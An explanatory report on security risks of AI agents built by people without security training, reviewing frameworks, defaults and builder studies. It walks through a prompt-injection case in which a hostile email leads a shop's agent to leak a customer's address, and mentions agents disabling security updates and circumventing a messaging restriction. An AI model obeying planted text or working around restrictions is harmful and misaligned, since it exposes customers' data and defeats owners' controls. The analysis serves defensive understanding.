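# Easy tools for building AI agents, and builders who lack established safety rules

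## What an AI agent is, and what the worry about new builders claims

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it chooses and carries out actions over several steps. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and by itself it produces only text. A tool is a function of another program that the model can call, such as a web search, a database lookup or a command that sends an email. With tools attached, the model's output has effects outside the conversation. NIST, the US standards agency, limited its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and left out chatbots that do not act on their own.

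At first, developers wrote the software around the model from scratch. Beginners may find this hard to do quickly, according to *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Agent frameworks, which are software libraries of ready-made parts for building agents, do much of this work, and more than a hundred open-source ones now exist. But frameworks can hide the text that passes to and from the model, according to *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The guide adds that customers often make mistakes because of wrong assumptions about the underlying code.

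A builder is anyone who assembles, configures and deploys an agent, whether or not they write code. A new builder is one without training or work experience in software security. People who worry about new builders believe that these builders deploy unsafe agents because they do not know the safety rules, and that better tools or standards would fix this.

### The agent loop

Suppose the owner of a small online shop spends her evenings answering questions about deliveries. She sets up an agent with three tools: one reads new messages in the shop's inbox, one looks up orders in the shop's database, and one sends email from the shop's address. In a few lines of instructions, she tells the agent to answer customers' questions about their orders. The agent runs on a rented server, and she controls it through a web page where she can type new instructions and see what it has done. This is an ordinary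 use of an agent. Anthropic names customer support as one of two especially promising uses, partly because tools can fetch a customer's order history.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An agent like the shop's works the same way. The software around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message or a request to run a tool with particular inputs. If the output is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request.

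A customer of the shop emails to ask where her parcel is. The software places her email in the context, which is the text the model works from. The model produces a request to look up her order. The lookup tool returns her name, address and delivery status, and the software adds these to the context. The model then produces a request to send a reply, the email tool sends it, and the loop ends with a short note for the owner.

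Nobody fixed that sequence in advance. Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer has set its steps, and an "agent" if the model directs its own. A workflow for the shop would pick out the order number, fetch the delivery status and fill in a template every time. The agent can cope with a customer who has forgotten her order number and also wants to change the address, but the owner cannot list beforehand everything it will do. The owner is also unlikely to read along, since a single turn of the loop can run to hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin.

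The context also mixes text from very different sources. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, with the latest tool result at the end. Codex labels the items in its prompts with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, but the model receives them all as one long sequence. In the shop's agent, the owner's instructions and a stranger's email are part of the same text.

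### What the agent can reach

To open the inbox, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, secret key or token that one program uses to prove to another that it is allowed access. A permission is an action the credential's holder may take, such as reading messages, deleting them or changing an order. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. For its job, the shop's agent needs to read orders but not change or delete them.

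In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom call strict adherence to least privilege critical for agents. Their examples of excessive access include a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They add that an attacker who steals an agent's key can act under the agent's identity. They say theft is easier when an organisation never changes its keys, protects them poorly or shares one key among several agents.

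A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach or damage. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox that controls which folders the tool may write to and whether it may use the network. Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover tools that a user adds from elsewhere, which have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox around the shop's whole agent could keep it away from other files on the server, but would still leave a large gap, because the agent's job is to send email and the sandbox would have to allow that. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result for an agent that answers questions from a company database. Isolating the code it runs removes many threats, but information can still leak through its answers.

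Owners can give an agent new abilities, such as printing postage labels, by installing skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and often code. The instructions enter the model's context and the code may run on the owner's server, so installing a skill means trusting a stranger with some of the agent's access. The six agencies warn that attackers publish malicious components under names that match or resemble those of legitimate ones.

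### How a hostile email discloses a customer's data

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had written it. Suppose someone writes to the shop to get a customer's home address. The message resembles an ordinary enquiry, but part of it addresses the agent and asks for that customer's details. The software puts the whole message into the context, as it does with every message. If the injection works, the model's next output is a request to look up the customer's order. The lookup tool runs because the agent's credential is valid and its permissions cover every order in the database. The address enters the context, the model writes a reply that includes it, and the email tool sends the reply.

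Each program has worked as its makers designed it, and nobody has stolen a password or broken into any software. The shop's records show an authorised agent looking up an order and answering an email. The six agencies warn that when a harmful action is taken under a trusted identity, the logs appear legitimate and the owner finds out late.

The cause lies in how language models handle text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparison with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a field on a web page, such as a search box, and the database carries them out. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as a command. David C argues that a language model allows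 no such separation, because internally it only predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour its owner's instructions, or label outside material, and both make an attack less likely to succeed, but this leaves open whether any measure can rule one out. A model also does not respond in the same way every time, so a planted text that fails once may work later.

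Security specialists call a program with wide access a "confused deputy" when an outsider gets it to use that access on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models inherently confusable, so he estimates the stakes by imagining that the attacker held the agent's tools directly and asking what the worst outcome would be. In the shop's case, a stranger could read the inbox, search all the orders and write to anyone from the shop's address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who examine an email assistant, add that besides disclosing information, an attack could send messages in the victim's name and delete or hide messages that the victim needed to see. An attacker may only need to be able to send the victim an email.

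In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, offers a test that a layperson can apply. He argues that data theft becomes easy when one agent has access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders can write, and a means of sending information out. The shop's agent has all three, one from each tool, though no single tool looks dangerous. Removing one would close this route to the data, but the owner would lose a useful function. Without the email tool, for instance, she would have to go back to sending every reply herself.

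Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a narrower fix for a furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot. The software around the model does not release any other customer's records during a conversation, whatever the model requests. The shop owner could do the same if she had a reliable way to tell who was writing (the sender's name on an email proves little) and if she thought to restrict the lookup tool.

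### Three kinds of harm

The hostile email is a case of an attacker misusing the agent. So is a malicious skill, where the attacker gets access through a package the owner installed.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by misreading its owner. The shop owner types "clear the complaints before the weekend", wanting the agent to look into each one and answer it, but the agent sends every complainant a note that the case is closed. The six agencies describe an agent told to keep a system running without interruption, which switches off security updates because they require a restart. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent with unrestricted access to a computer's command line might accidentally delete large numbers of files. Filters against hostile text don't prevent these mistakes. Denying the agent permission to delete files would protect them, and requiring approval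 for each email would have given the shop owner a chance to catch the notes before they went out.

An exposed instance is a running copy of an agent whose control page is reachable from the public internet. If the page has no working login, a stranger who finds it can instruct the agent as its owner would, without having to hide instructions in an email. Besides the agent's tools, the stranger may find the user's requests, business data and the keys to other services, because an agent tends to gather these in one place. The agencies say this makes an agent an attractive target.

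An open control page is an ordinary software fault. In its request for information, NIST sets aside weaknesses that agents share with other programs, such as broken authentication (faulty checks on who is logging in). It concentrates on risks that come from the model inside the agent: hostile data, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and models that cause harm even though nobody has tampered with them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats.

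Separating these problems matters for the worry about new builders because the missing knowledge differs from case to case. Someone who has run web servers for years will probably know to put a login on the control page, but may never have had to think about an email containing instructions that the agent might follow. The login doesn't protect against that email, because it arrives through the channel the owner set up for customers. A count of "insecure agents" that consists entirely of open control pages is therefore little help in judging how common prompt injection is, and even less help in judging how often agents misread their owners.

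### The worry in five premises

Willison's strongest warning is for people who combine tools themselves. He writes that when researchers found holes of this kind in commercial products, the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly. When users combine the tools themselves, there is no vendor to fix the holes. Moving from this warning to a general claim about new builders, and to a remedy, requires five premises, any of which could be false.

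Premise 1 is that easy tools let people deploy agents without knowing how to secure them. Ease of use alone does not establish this, because a simple product can still require a password on the control page before it starts, or connect to the order database with read-only access. Such secure defaults, which are settings that are safe unless someone deliberately changes them, would spare the shop owner decisions she may not know exist. The premise is wrong if the common products have these defaults, or if getting an agent to do real work still takes an engineer.

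Premise 2 is that many such people do so. A large number of downloads is not enough to show this, because download counts don't show how many people are building agents or what training they have. The premise would be weaker if most builders turned out to know software security, or if newcomers' agents mostly stayed experiments that couldn't reach customer data or send anything. Being able to program doesn't mean that someone knows security, since many programmers have never worked on it.

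Premise 3 is that there are settled safety norms these builders could follow. A list of recommendations is not enough, because a settled norm is a safety rule that people agree on, that is known to work, and that can be checked for compliance. Everyone might agree with "Take care with untrusted text", but no one could check whether the shop owner had complied. It would count against the premise if specialists disagreed about what to do, or if agents that follow the accepted rules failed as often as the rest. In either case, the new builder's ignorance would matter less than it seems, because there would be little to know.

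Premise 4, that new builders' agents are less safe because their builders do not know those norms, is a claim about causes and the hardest to test. The competence gap is the difference between what safe deployment of an agent requires and what its builder knows how to do. Finding that new builders run less safe agents would not show that this gap is responsible, because they may also use different products or give their agents riskier jobs. A useful test would compare people who differ in knowledge but use the same product for the same task under the same time pressure. If trained people leave their agents just as open, ignorance is a poor explanation. The premise also weakens if builders know the rule and skip it. The shop owner may have less reason to follow it because a leak would expose her customer's address rather than her own. Another possible cause is a flaw in the product that no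 builder could have noticed.

Premise 5, the last, is that tools or standards can supply what new builders lack. It would fail if protective settings were so inconvenient that builders switched them off, or if standards never reached a shop with one employee. Some decisions may also be impossible to hand over. Only the owner, for example, can say which customer details a reply may contain. Premise 5 does not depend on premise 4. If people who know the rules neglect them too, a course in agent security will change little, but a control page that requires a password will still protect both careless experts and beginners.

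## How building an agent became easy, and which security decisions remain

Hardly anyone disputes that building an agent has become easy. According to Premise 1, the easy tools also let people deploy agents without knowing how to secure them, but this is truer of some tools than others. People now build agents in at least five ways, some of which require years of programming experience and others none.

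### Five ways to build an agent

The most demanding way to build an agent is to write a program that calls a language model directly, through the interface its maker offers programmers. The builder writes the whole agent loop herself and, for the shop's agent, the code that opens the inbox and searches the orders. In exchange, she can inspect everything outside the model. If the agent does something odd, she can print the exact text the model received and find the line that ran the tool.

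Agent frameworks supply the loop. LangChain, which Wang and colleagues found in more projects than any other framework, advertises agents "in under 10 lines of code". Its standard function for building agents has the loop built in, according to its release notes. CrewAI, another framework, has the builder describe a "crew" of agents by their roles and tasks. With either framework, the builder still writes some code, but most of the program is hidden in the library. Wang and colleagues report that about 42% of developers found LangChain's nested layers a hindrance when they needed something unusual, and some described going through seven layers of code to make one change. These layers can also make it hard for a builder to find the line that runs a tool and add a check there.

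In a visual builder, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio or n8n, she fills in forms or connects boxes on a diagram, and normally never looks at the code beneath it. She doesn't need to program or, where the vendor hosts the agent, run a server. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a comparison of agent products, n8n offers separate roles for different users, company-wide sign-in, records of activity and steps that wait for a person's approval. The comparison relies on feature lists and reported configurations, so it doesn't show how many builders turn these features on. Several of the features are also designed for organisations; separate roles, for example, are of little use to a shop with one employee.

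Ready-made agents remove the design work too. The user installs one, such as the personal assistant OpenClaw or the programming agents Codex and Claude Code, and connects it to her files and accounts. She still decides what it can access, though she may know nothing about the instructions inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the default permissions of such agents. Claude Code allows common actions and asks about dangerous ones. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI start with tighter restrictions, and OpenClaw restricts the agent itself but allows the tools inside its sandbox. The tight settings are the safest, but they take the most work to configure, and users often loosen them and later forget that they did.

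Finally, a person can ask an AI model to write the agent. The result is a vibe-coded application, which is software that a model has written from plain-language requests and that hardly anyone has read. The code can be inspected, but people who can't read code judge the agent by whether it works, which is a poor test of security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reviews early studies that found vulnerabilities in a substantial fraction of model-written programs, even when the programs ran correctly. Those studies concern programs in general. The problem may be worse for agents, because the model that writes the code can also set how much access the agent gets, and the person who asked for the agent may never learn that there was a choice.

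### Nine decisions in every agent

Every deployed agent reflects the same nine security decisions, even if nobody made them deliberately. Two are about access: who can reach the agent, and how they prove who they are. People can reach the shop's agent through the owner's control page or the inbox, and an answer that works for one may not work for the other. Three more decisions determine what the agent can do: which credentials it holds, which tools it may use and where it runs. If the owner gives it her own database password, it can also delete orders. Someone also has to decide whose text the agent trusts and which of its actions need approval. The last two decisions, what the agent records and who updates it, matter once the owner has turned to other things.

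Every running agent handles each of these security decisions in some way, even if its owner never made a choice. If the owner never considers whether emails need approval, the agent will send them all without it and still seem to work well.

The list broadly matches what professional testers look for. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which reports on attempts to break into agents with their operators' consent, recommends four controls for every agent: sandboxing, fine-grained access control, cleaning of inputs and outputs, and logging with monitoring. The testers found that ordinary logs recorded what agents did to the computers around them, but actions were rarely blocked beforehand because that would have hindered the agent.

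Makers of agent software answer these questions very differently. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects, mostly by reading their source code. About 17% run tools directly on the host computer without isolation. Another 45% run them as separate processes, which isolates them only weakly, and the rest use containers or stricter sandboxes. About 40% keep no record of security events. Hu found the projects through keyword searches and references, so these shares don't describe agent software as a whole. AI agents did some of the reading, though human researchers checked 15 projects and agreed with the first labels 94% of the time. Hu also reports that strong isolation and strict rules usually go together, but the stated overlap of 89% of projects is impossible if only 31% use containers.

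Some tools limit the security decisions a builder can make. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), the hosted platform Agentverse has no permission system for individual agents, and all agents under one account share the same passwords and keys. A builder who wanted to follow least privilege, giving each agent only the access it needs, would have to open a separate account for each one. An insecure agent on such a platform is therefore weak evidence that its builder lacked security knowledge.

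### Three versions of the email agent

Suppose the shop owner builds her email agent three times: as a program of her own, with LangChain, and in Copilot Studio.

Her own program has only the protections she writes into it. With LangChain, she writes a short function for each of the three tools and gives them to the framework with her instructions. The framework then runs only those functions, which limits the tools the agent has. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this capability gating. He distinguishes it from authorization, which determines for each call whether the agent may use a tool in this particular way, with these values, on behalf of this person. He read the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex (another framework), and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. By default, all three limit the list of tools, but none checks the values against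 a policy before the tool runs.

The shop's framework can therefore check whether the model has supplied an order number in the right format, but it does not check whether the order belongs to the person who wrote the email. The hostile email exploits this gap. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated a similar failure with a mock payment system. He gave LangChain a fixed malicious request to pay a merchant's earnings into an attacker's account, and the framework carried it out. The same request failed when a separate program first checked the account against a list of approved ones.

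In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi came to the same conclusion about three frameworks in *Delegation Without Trust*. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, LangChain's companion framework for complicated sequences of steps, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three had built-in authorization, and an agent under an attacker's control could use any tool available to it. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product to fill this gap, and Mellafe Zuvic proposes a tool of his own, so all of them have a reason to find the gap important. Their claim that the gap exists is easier to accept, because anyone can read the code, and none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

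The framework makers say openly that securing an agent is the developer's job. In its security policy, LangChain tells developers to use read-only credentials, run agents in containers, and assume that a model may use a credential in any way the permissions allow. It also advises them to consider speaking with their company's security team, which the shop doesn't have. Microsoft likewise makes developers who use its Agent Framework responsible for validating inputs, securing data flows and configuring tools. LangChain offers an approval step that pauses the agent so that a person can approve, change or reject an action, but the builder has to add it and specify which tools it covers. All other tools run immediately, without approval.

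Copilot Studio has more protective defaults. Microsoft turns on sign-in for every new agent, and people can chat with the agent only in Teams, the company's workplace messaging program, until the builder changes this. If she chooses "No authentication", anyone with the link can use the agent. Microsoft warns her about this and says that such an agent can reach only public information. The product's older "classic" chatbots start without sign-in, so the company appears to have made the default stricter for agents. An administrator can also overrule the builder by requiring sign-in, and Microsoft then blocks any published agent that lacks it from answering anyone until its settings comply. In the shop, the builder and the administrator are the same person, so this safeguard works only if she knows to set the rule.

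The table shows who makes each decision if the owner does only what is needed to get the agent answering emails. "Nobody" means the agent works even though no one has considered the matter. Identity has two rows because of the two entrances.

| Decision | Her own program | LangChain | Copilot Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the agent directly | Builder | Builder | Microsoft |
| How those people prove who they are | Nobody | Nobody | Microsoft |
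| How a customer who emails proves who she is | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Which credentials the agent holds | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Which tools it may use | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Where it runs | Builder | Builder | Microsoft |
| Whose text it trusts | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Which actions need approval | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What it records | Nobody | Nobody | Microsoft |
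| Who updates it | Nobody | Nobody | Microsoft |

LangChain's column matches that of the hand-written program. The framework removes most of the programming but leaves the builder all the same security decisions, so premise 1 holds for frameworks of this type. A builder may even have fewer occasions to think about security, because she no longer writes the line that runs a tool, where she might have wondered what could go wrong.

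Premise 1 is only half right about Copilot Studio. An owner who knows nothing about servers gets a login, a hosted machine and updates by default, and she would have to change a setting to open the chat to strangers. But nobody yet makes the three decisions that matter for the hostile email, which sign-in does not stop. As the builder, she also chooses the credentials, and she may not realise that connecting her own account lets the agent see everything she can.

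The choice of model also affects security, though builders may think of it mainly as a question of price. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test in which 27 models received planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 19% of cases on average, and the 12 cheaper ones in 60%. Some models in both groups did much worse than the average flagship, and he gives no margin of error for the difference. The figures count attempts in a test environment, where no real harm could follow. Still, a shop owner who switches to a cheaper model could make her agent less secure without changing any security settings.

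### What developers ask for help with

A December 2025 study of frameworks by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of what builders deal with once they have started. The researchers collected public projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A project's name or description had to contain "agent" together with "AI", "LLM" or "assistant". The project also needed a description file, more than ten stars (a mark of interest from other users), at least a handful of copies made by others, and some activity between 2022 and July 2025. This left 1,575 projects. After removing duplicates and empty posts, the researchers had 8,710 discussions from these projects and used GPT-4 to condense each into one sentence. To compare the ten leading frameworks, they gathered 11,910 more discussions from projects that used them.

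The study concludes that LangChain and CrewAI make it easier for beginners to start, though its assessment of both is mixed. It credits LangChain with more than 500 worked examples and a large community but also describes a steep learning curve, and it first calls CrewAI's documentation insufficient, then praises it. AutoGen and LangChain did best for quick prototypes.

The paper's introduction attributes 25.6% of developers' problems to task termination, meaning that agents fail to stop when they should. The results section gives 21.63% for task termination and 25.61% for problems connecting to outside services, including permission errors and missing libraries, so the introduction probably uses the wrong number. Incompatible versions account for 23.53%. Each of these problems either prevents an agent from working or keeps it running after it should have finished.

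The study sorts problems into four domains (logic, tools, performance and versions), none of which is security. It includes permission errors, but as obstacles to getting a tool to run. Security comes up once outside this classification, in an analysis of 399 comments about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers note there that one program kept credentials in a settings file that it copied to the cloud.

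This silence could have causes other than builders not thinking about security. People open a discussion when something fails, and having far too much access doesn't make an agent fail. The researchers asked GPT-4 for information about the development process in general, so a one-sentence summary could easily have left out a passing remark about passwords. Serious flaws may also never reach a public forum. LangChain, for example, directs people who find vulnerabilities to a separate reporting programme. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) looked specifically for security problems in discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found enough to classify. Among the most frequent was the unsafe loading of stored data, which can let an attacker's code run.

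A second study, *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (Asgari, Panichella and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,191 questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and 64,098 problem reports from 18 GitHub projects. None of the 20 resulting topics is security either. The topics came from an algorithm that groups texts by the words they share, so the researchers' own expectations are less likely to have kept security out. The nearest topic, with 8.91% of the GitHub reports, concerns friction with policies, templates and guardrails, including cases where a validation rule gets in the developer's way. These reports were also among the hardest to resolve. The algorithm will miss a subject that is uncommon or scattered over many topics, so developers may still raise security at times, but the result suggests that they seldom ask for help because of it. A beginner who learns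 by fixing whatever breaks could build a working agent without ever having to consider who else might use it.

### Whether maintained parts make agents safer

A framework could still make an agent safer than one its builder programmed alone. The shop owner's own program contains her mistakes, and nobody else will look for them. A popular library has many users and some people whose job is to repair it. LangChain accepts vulnerability reports for packages with roughly 50,000 or more downloads a day, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2026. One repair protects everyone who installs the new version. A framework can also provide the approval step, which is difficult to program well because the agent has to pause halfway through a task, save its state and resume after a person has decided. A builder who had to write that herself might give up on approvals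 altogether.

This is a good argument for using a framework instead of home-made code, at least for someone who already knows which protections she wants. It is consistent with the table, because fixes to LangChain's code don't change the owner's decisions. If she has given the agent a password that can delete orders, that isn't a flaw in the library that anyone could report.

The argument also depends on who maintains the parts. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet. These servers are ready-made connections through which agents use tools. More than 40% of them offered their tools without requiring a login. Zhou's team also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth, a common login standard, and found at least one flaw in how each server used it. A beginner who replaces her own code with one of these servers may well end up less secure.

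Even well-maintained parts protect only people who install the updates. Wang and colleagues report that LangChain's upgrades often break existing programs and that AutoGen's move from version 0.2 to 0.4 brought a completely incompatible design. If an update stops a shop owner's agent from answering customers, she has a good reason to put off the next one, but her agent then keeps the flaws that the next update would have fixed.

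## Who is building agents

According to premise 2, many people without security training deploy agents. Nobody has taken a census of builders to confirm this, and the figures people quote instead count different things. The GitHub study by Wang and colleagues counted projects, while internet scans for exposed copies of OpenClaw count installations. Surveys of companies often count firms, and surveys of programmers count everyone who uses agents, including people who didn't set them up.

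Each figure also covers a different population, and most would miss the shop owner. She hasn't published any code, so she isn't on GitHub. She has no head of security to answer a survey. An internet scan would find her agent only if strangers could reach its control page.

### Teams that build agents for a living

Researchers know most about professional teams. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. They found the interviewees through their professional networks and at technical events. They distributed the survey at a University of California, Berkeley summit on agents, at a meetup on agents in production, through a Berkeley online course, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. The main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems already in production or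 in a pilot.

Every question was optional, and only 111 of the 306 builders said what stage their system had reached. About four in five of those 111 had a system in production or a pilot, so the numbers don't mean that only 86 of the 306 got an agent into use. Because people skipped questions, many of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

| Result | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
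| Team wrote its own code instead of using a framework | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
| System uses a framework | 61% | About 29 survey answers |
| Agent runs at most about ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Agent retrieves confidential or sensitive data | 69% | About 29 survey answers |
| Agent mainly serves the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 survey answers |

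In a random sample of 29, a share of 69% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, so the true share among all deployed agents could differ from 69% by more than that.

The two results on frameworks seem to contradict each other, probably because the interviews and the survey reached different people. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams belonged to large or well-established organisations. Their engineers said the agent loop is simple to write, frameworks fit badly with a company's own systems, and company policy sometimes forbids outside libraries. Two teams had started with a framework such as CrewAI and replaced it before going into production. Engineers like these need easy tools less than the beginners Wang and colleagues describe.

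The agents in the study are also much more restricted than the shop's. Codex can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, but 47% of the deployed systems stop for a person after fewer than five steps. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance, so Anthropic would probably call many of these systems workflows. Pan and colleagues found looser limits when they included prototypes and research systems. A beginner's agent may well be more like a prototype than a bank's production system, in which case beginners' agents run with looser limits than the 68% figure suggests.

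The interviewed teams said they put correct output ahead of security and relied on the design of the system to keep it safe. Six teams let their agents read but not change anything. Three used sandboxes or simulated environments, and one put a layer of restricted functions between the agent and the company's live systems. Another gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. Read-only access would have done little against the hostile email to the shop, because the attacker only wanted to read an address. This limitation matters if close to 69% of deployed agents do retrieve confidential data.

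The survey is weaker evidence that professionals neglect security. To support this claim, Pan and colleagues cite the low ranking respondents gave to "Compliance and User Trust", a category that includes privacy. But the questionnaire put defence against manipulation in a different category, along with testing and connecting older systems, so respondents never ranked security by itself. Only about 29 of them ranked the categories.

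*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) is more recent and covers an even narrower group. Between February and May 2026, Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering, such as programming agents. Fifteen worked at large technology companies, three at companies outside the IT industry, one at a mid-sized technology company and one at a startup. The researchers deliberately favoured large companies because these tend to start early and have the computing power. Some of the interviewees may make the products that beginners use.

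These builders know about the risks but do not always act on them. One who works on a commercial programming agent said everyone knows it is dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. Lyu and colleagues report that teams were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might make an agent perform worse.

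They then surveyed 80 builders, 55 of whom they found through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. This brought in people from more places, with six months to 32 years of industry experience. About 81% rated it effective to enforce the most important limits in the software around the model, for instance through least privilege or human approval, rather than rely on written instructions to the model. The Prolific respondents had to describe an agent they had built, and the researchers discarded nine of the 89 submissions that lacked evidence of this. That is sensible in a study of professional practice, but it could also exclude beginners who had built a working agent but couldn't explain it.

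### Why such studies miss new builders

The shop owner would probably not have taken part in either study. She doesn't attend summits on agents, and no colleague would have forwarded her the link. If she had found the survey by Pan and colleagues, she would have been asked as many as 47 questions, some of them technical, such as how many models her system combines. The survey may have reached some beginners through the Berkeley online course. But only 108 of the 306 respondents gave their role, and most of those were technical professionals, many of them software and machine learning engineers.

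Pan and colleagues present their work as a record of leading practice, not of all agent development. Lyu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to smaller firms, non-technical organisations or general users.

Some of the engineers in these samples may also be new builders, since a machine learning engineer can spend years improving models without having to think about who holds a database password. Job titles do not show whether a programmer knows security, so the two studies give no count of the programmers who do not. They also leave out most people who cannot program.

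Screening questions can also exclude relevant people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what an agent may do, recruited survey participants through industry contacts, LinkedIn and online communities for software development and agents. The researchers asked whether participants had noticed agents requesting permission, and ended the survey for those who said no. Some of those people may run agents that never ask. The survey would have excluded the shop owner, whose agent sends every email without approval.

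### Employees outside the software department

Most of the numbers on ordinary employees who build agents come from firms that sell security products. Nokod's *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026) reports a survey of 200 chief information security officers at large companies. According to the press release, these companies have on average four "business builders" for every professional developer, and some have ten. More than 80% of security teams lack a full view of what these employees build, and most organisations can track only 44% of it.

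A security chief can't know that she sees 44% of her company's programs unless she knows how many there are in total, including the ones she can't see, so that figure must be partly guesswork. The four-to-one ratio must be too, because personnel records could give her the number of professional developers but not the number of employees who build things in their spare hours. Nokod's press release doesn't include how the company chose the 200 respondents or worded its questions.

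Nokod's figures also cover far more than agents. They include apps and automations made with products such as Microsoft's Power Automate, and a simple rule that files invoices would count as much as an agent that reads customers' email. Nokod sells a product that finds and repairs programs built by business staff, so it benefits if companies believe they have many such programs and can't see them. The claim may still be true, since more than half of the security chiefs agreed that business users build applications for critical processes. The problem reflects badly on their own departments, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, except perhaps to get a bigger budget.

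A press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation for security education, reports that 82% of enterprises have AI agents they didn't know about. This is the share of firms with at least one such agent, so it doesn't show how many of these agents exist. Their builders aren't necessarily unskilled, since an experienced developer can also set up an agent without telling the security team.

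Vanta's *The “builder” boom breaking security* is based on records from the company's customers, not a survey. Vanta sells software for managing security and compliance and has more than 16,000 customers. The number of jobs it classes as builder roles grew by 311% in a year, and the number of "GTM engineers", who build tools for sales and marketing teams, grew by 1,329%. Vanta doesn't give the starting number of GTM engineers, so the increase could be from seven people to a hundred. The job titles show that companies now expect more of their staff to build things, but not whether those people have built agents or whether companies filled the posts with programmers.

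Vanta adds that a new category of alerts, "AI security", went from none to hundreds a month within a year. Even 900 alerts a month would affect at most about 6% of its customers. Nearly half the alerts concern machines that run suspicious or untrusted AI models, which need not be part of an agent. Vanta says that both technical and non-technical staff may be responsible. It ends the analysis by recommending its own product for managing the risk.

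Professional developers use easy tools too, so counting the tools' users wouldn't solve the problem. In an IBM survey, 65% of developers said they used low-code tools, which require little hand-written code, and 59% used tools that require none. The figures come from an undated blog post by Zenity, another company that sells security for agents, so they may be out of date. Only about a third of the respondents were willing to spend more than two hours learning a new AI development tool. An agent made in Copilot Studio could therefore have been built by a software engineer who was short of time.

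Companies that host visual builders can count agents more easily, because the agents run on their machines. Such a company could work out how many agents its customers have created, how many ran last month and how many can open a customer database. Account records don't normally show whether a customer has ever studied security. A vendor that wants to appear successful also has a reason to publish the number of agents created, which is always at least as large as the number in use.

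### Hobbyists and other private users

Some people with no technical background build agents. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes interviews with ten people who had built or modified an AI companion, six of whom had no programming experience when they began. Nine of the ten regarded the agent as a romantic partner. The participants had started with general-purpose models and added stored memories, tools or scheduled wake-ups that let the agent act at set times without a message. Such a companion may hold very private information even if it has no access to anyone else's data.

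The researchers recruited from people who had posted on social media about customising their companions, so six out of ten is not an estimate of the share of all builders who can't program. The figure also doesn't measure what participants knew about security.

*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) surveyed a larger sample of 436 people who had used OpenClaw. Students made up 42.2% of the sample, academics or researchers 21.1%, and industry professionals 36.7%. With nearly two thirds of its members studying or working in academia or research, this group is very different from the engineers whom Pan and colleagues reached.

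The participants may have had some training, however. About 59% had a postgraduate degree, but it could be in computer security or an unrelated field, and an "industry professional" could be an accountant or a network administrator. The researchers recruited through an online survey platform and through communities for AI tools and automation, so people with a strong interest in technology are probably overrepresented. They also accepted anyone who had used OpenClaw, including people who had tried it once on a computer someone else had set up.

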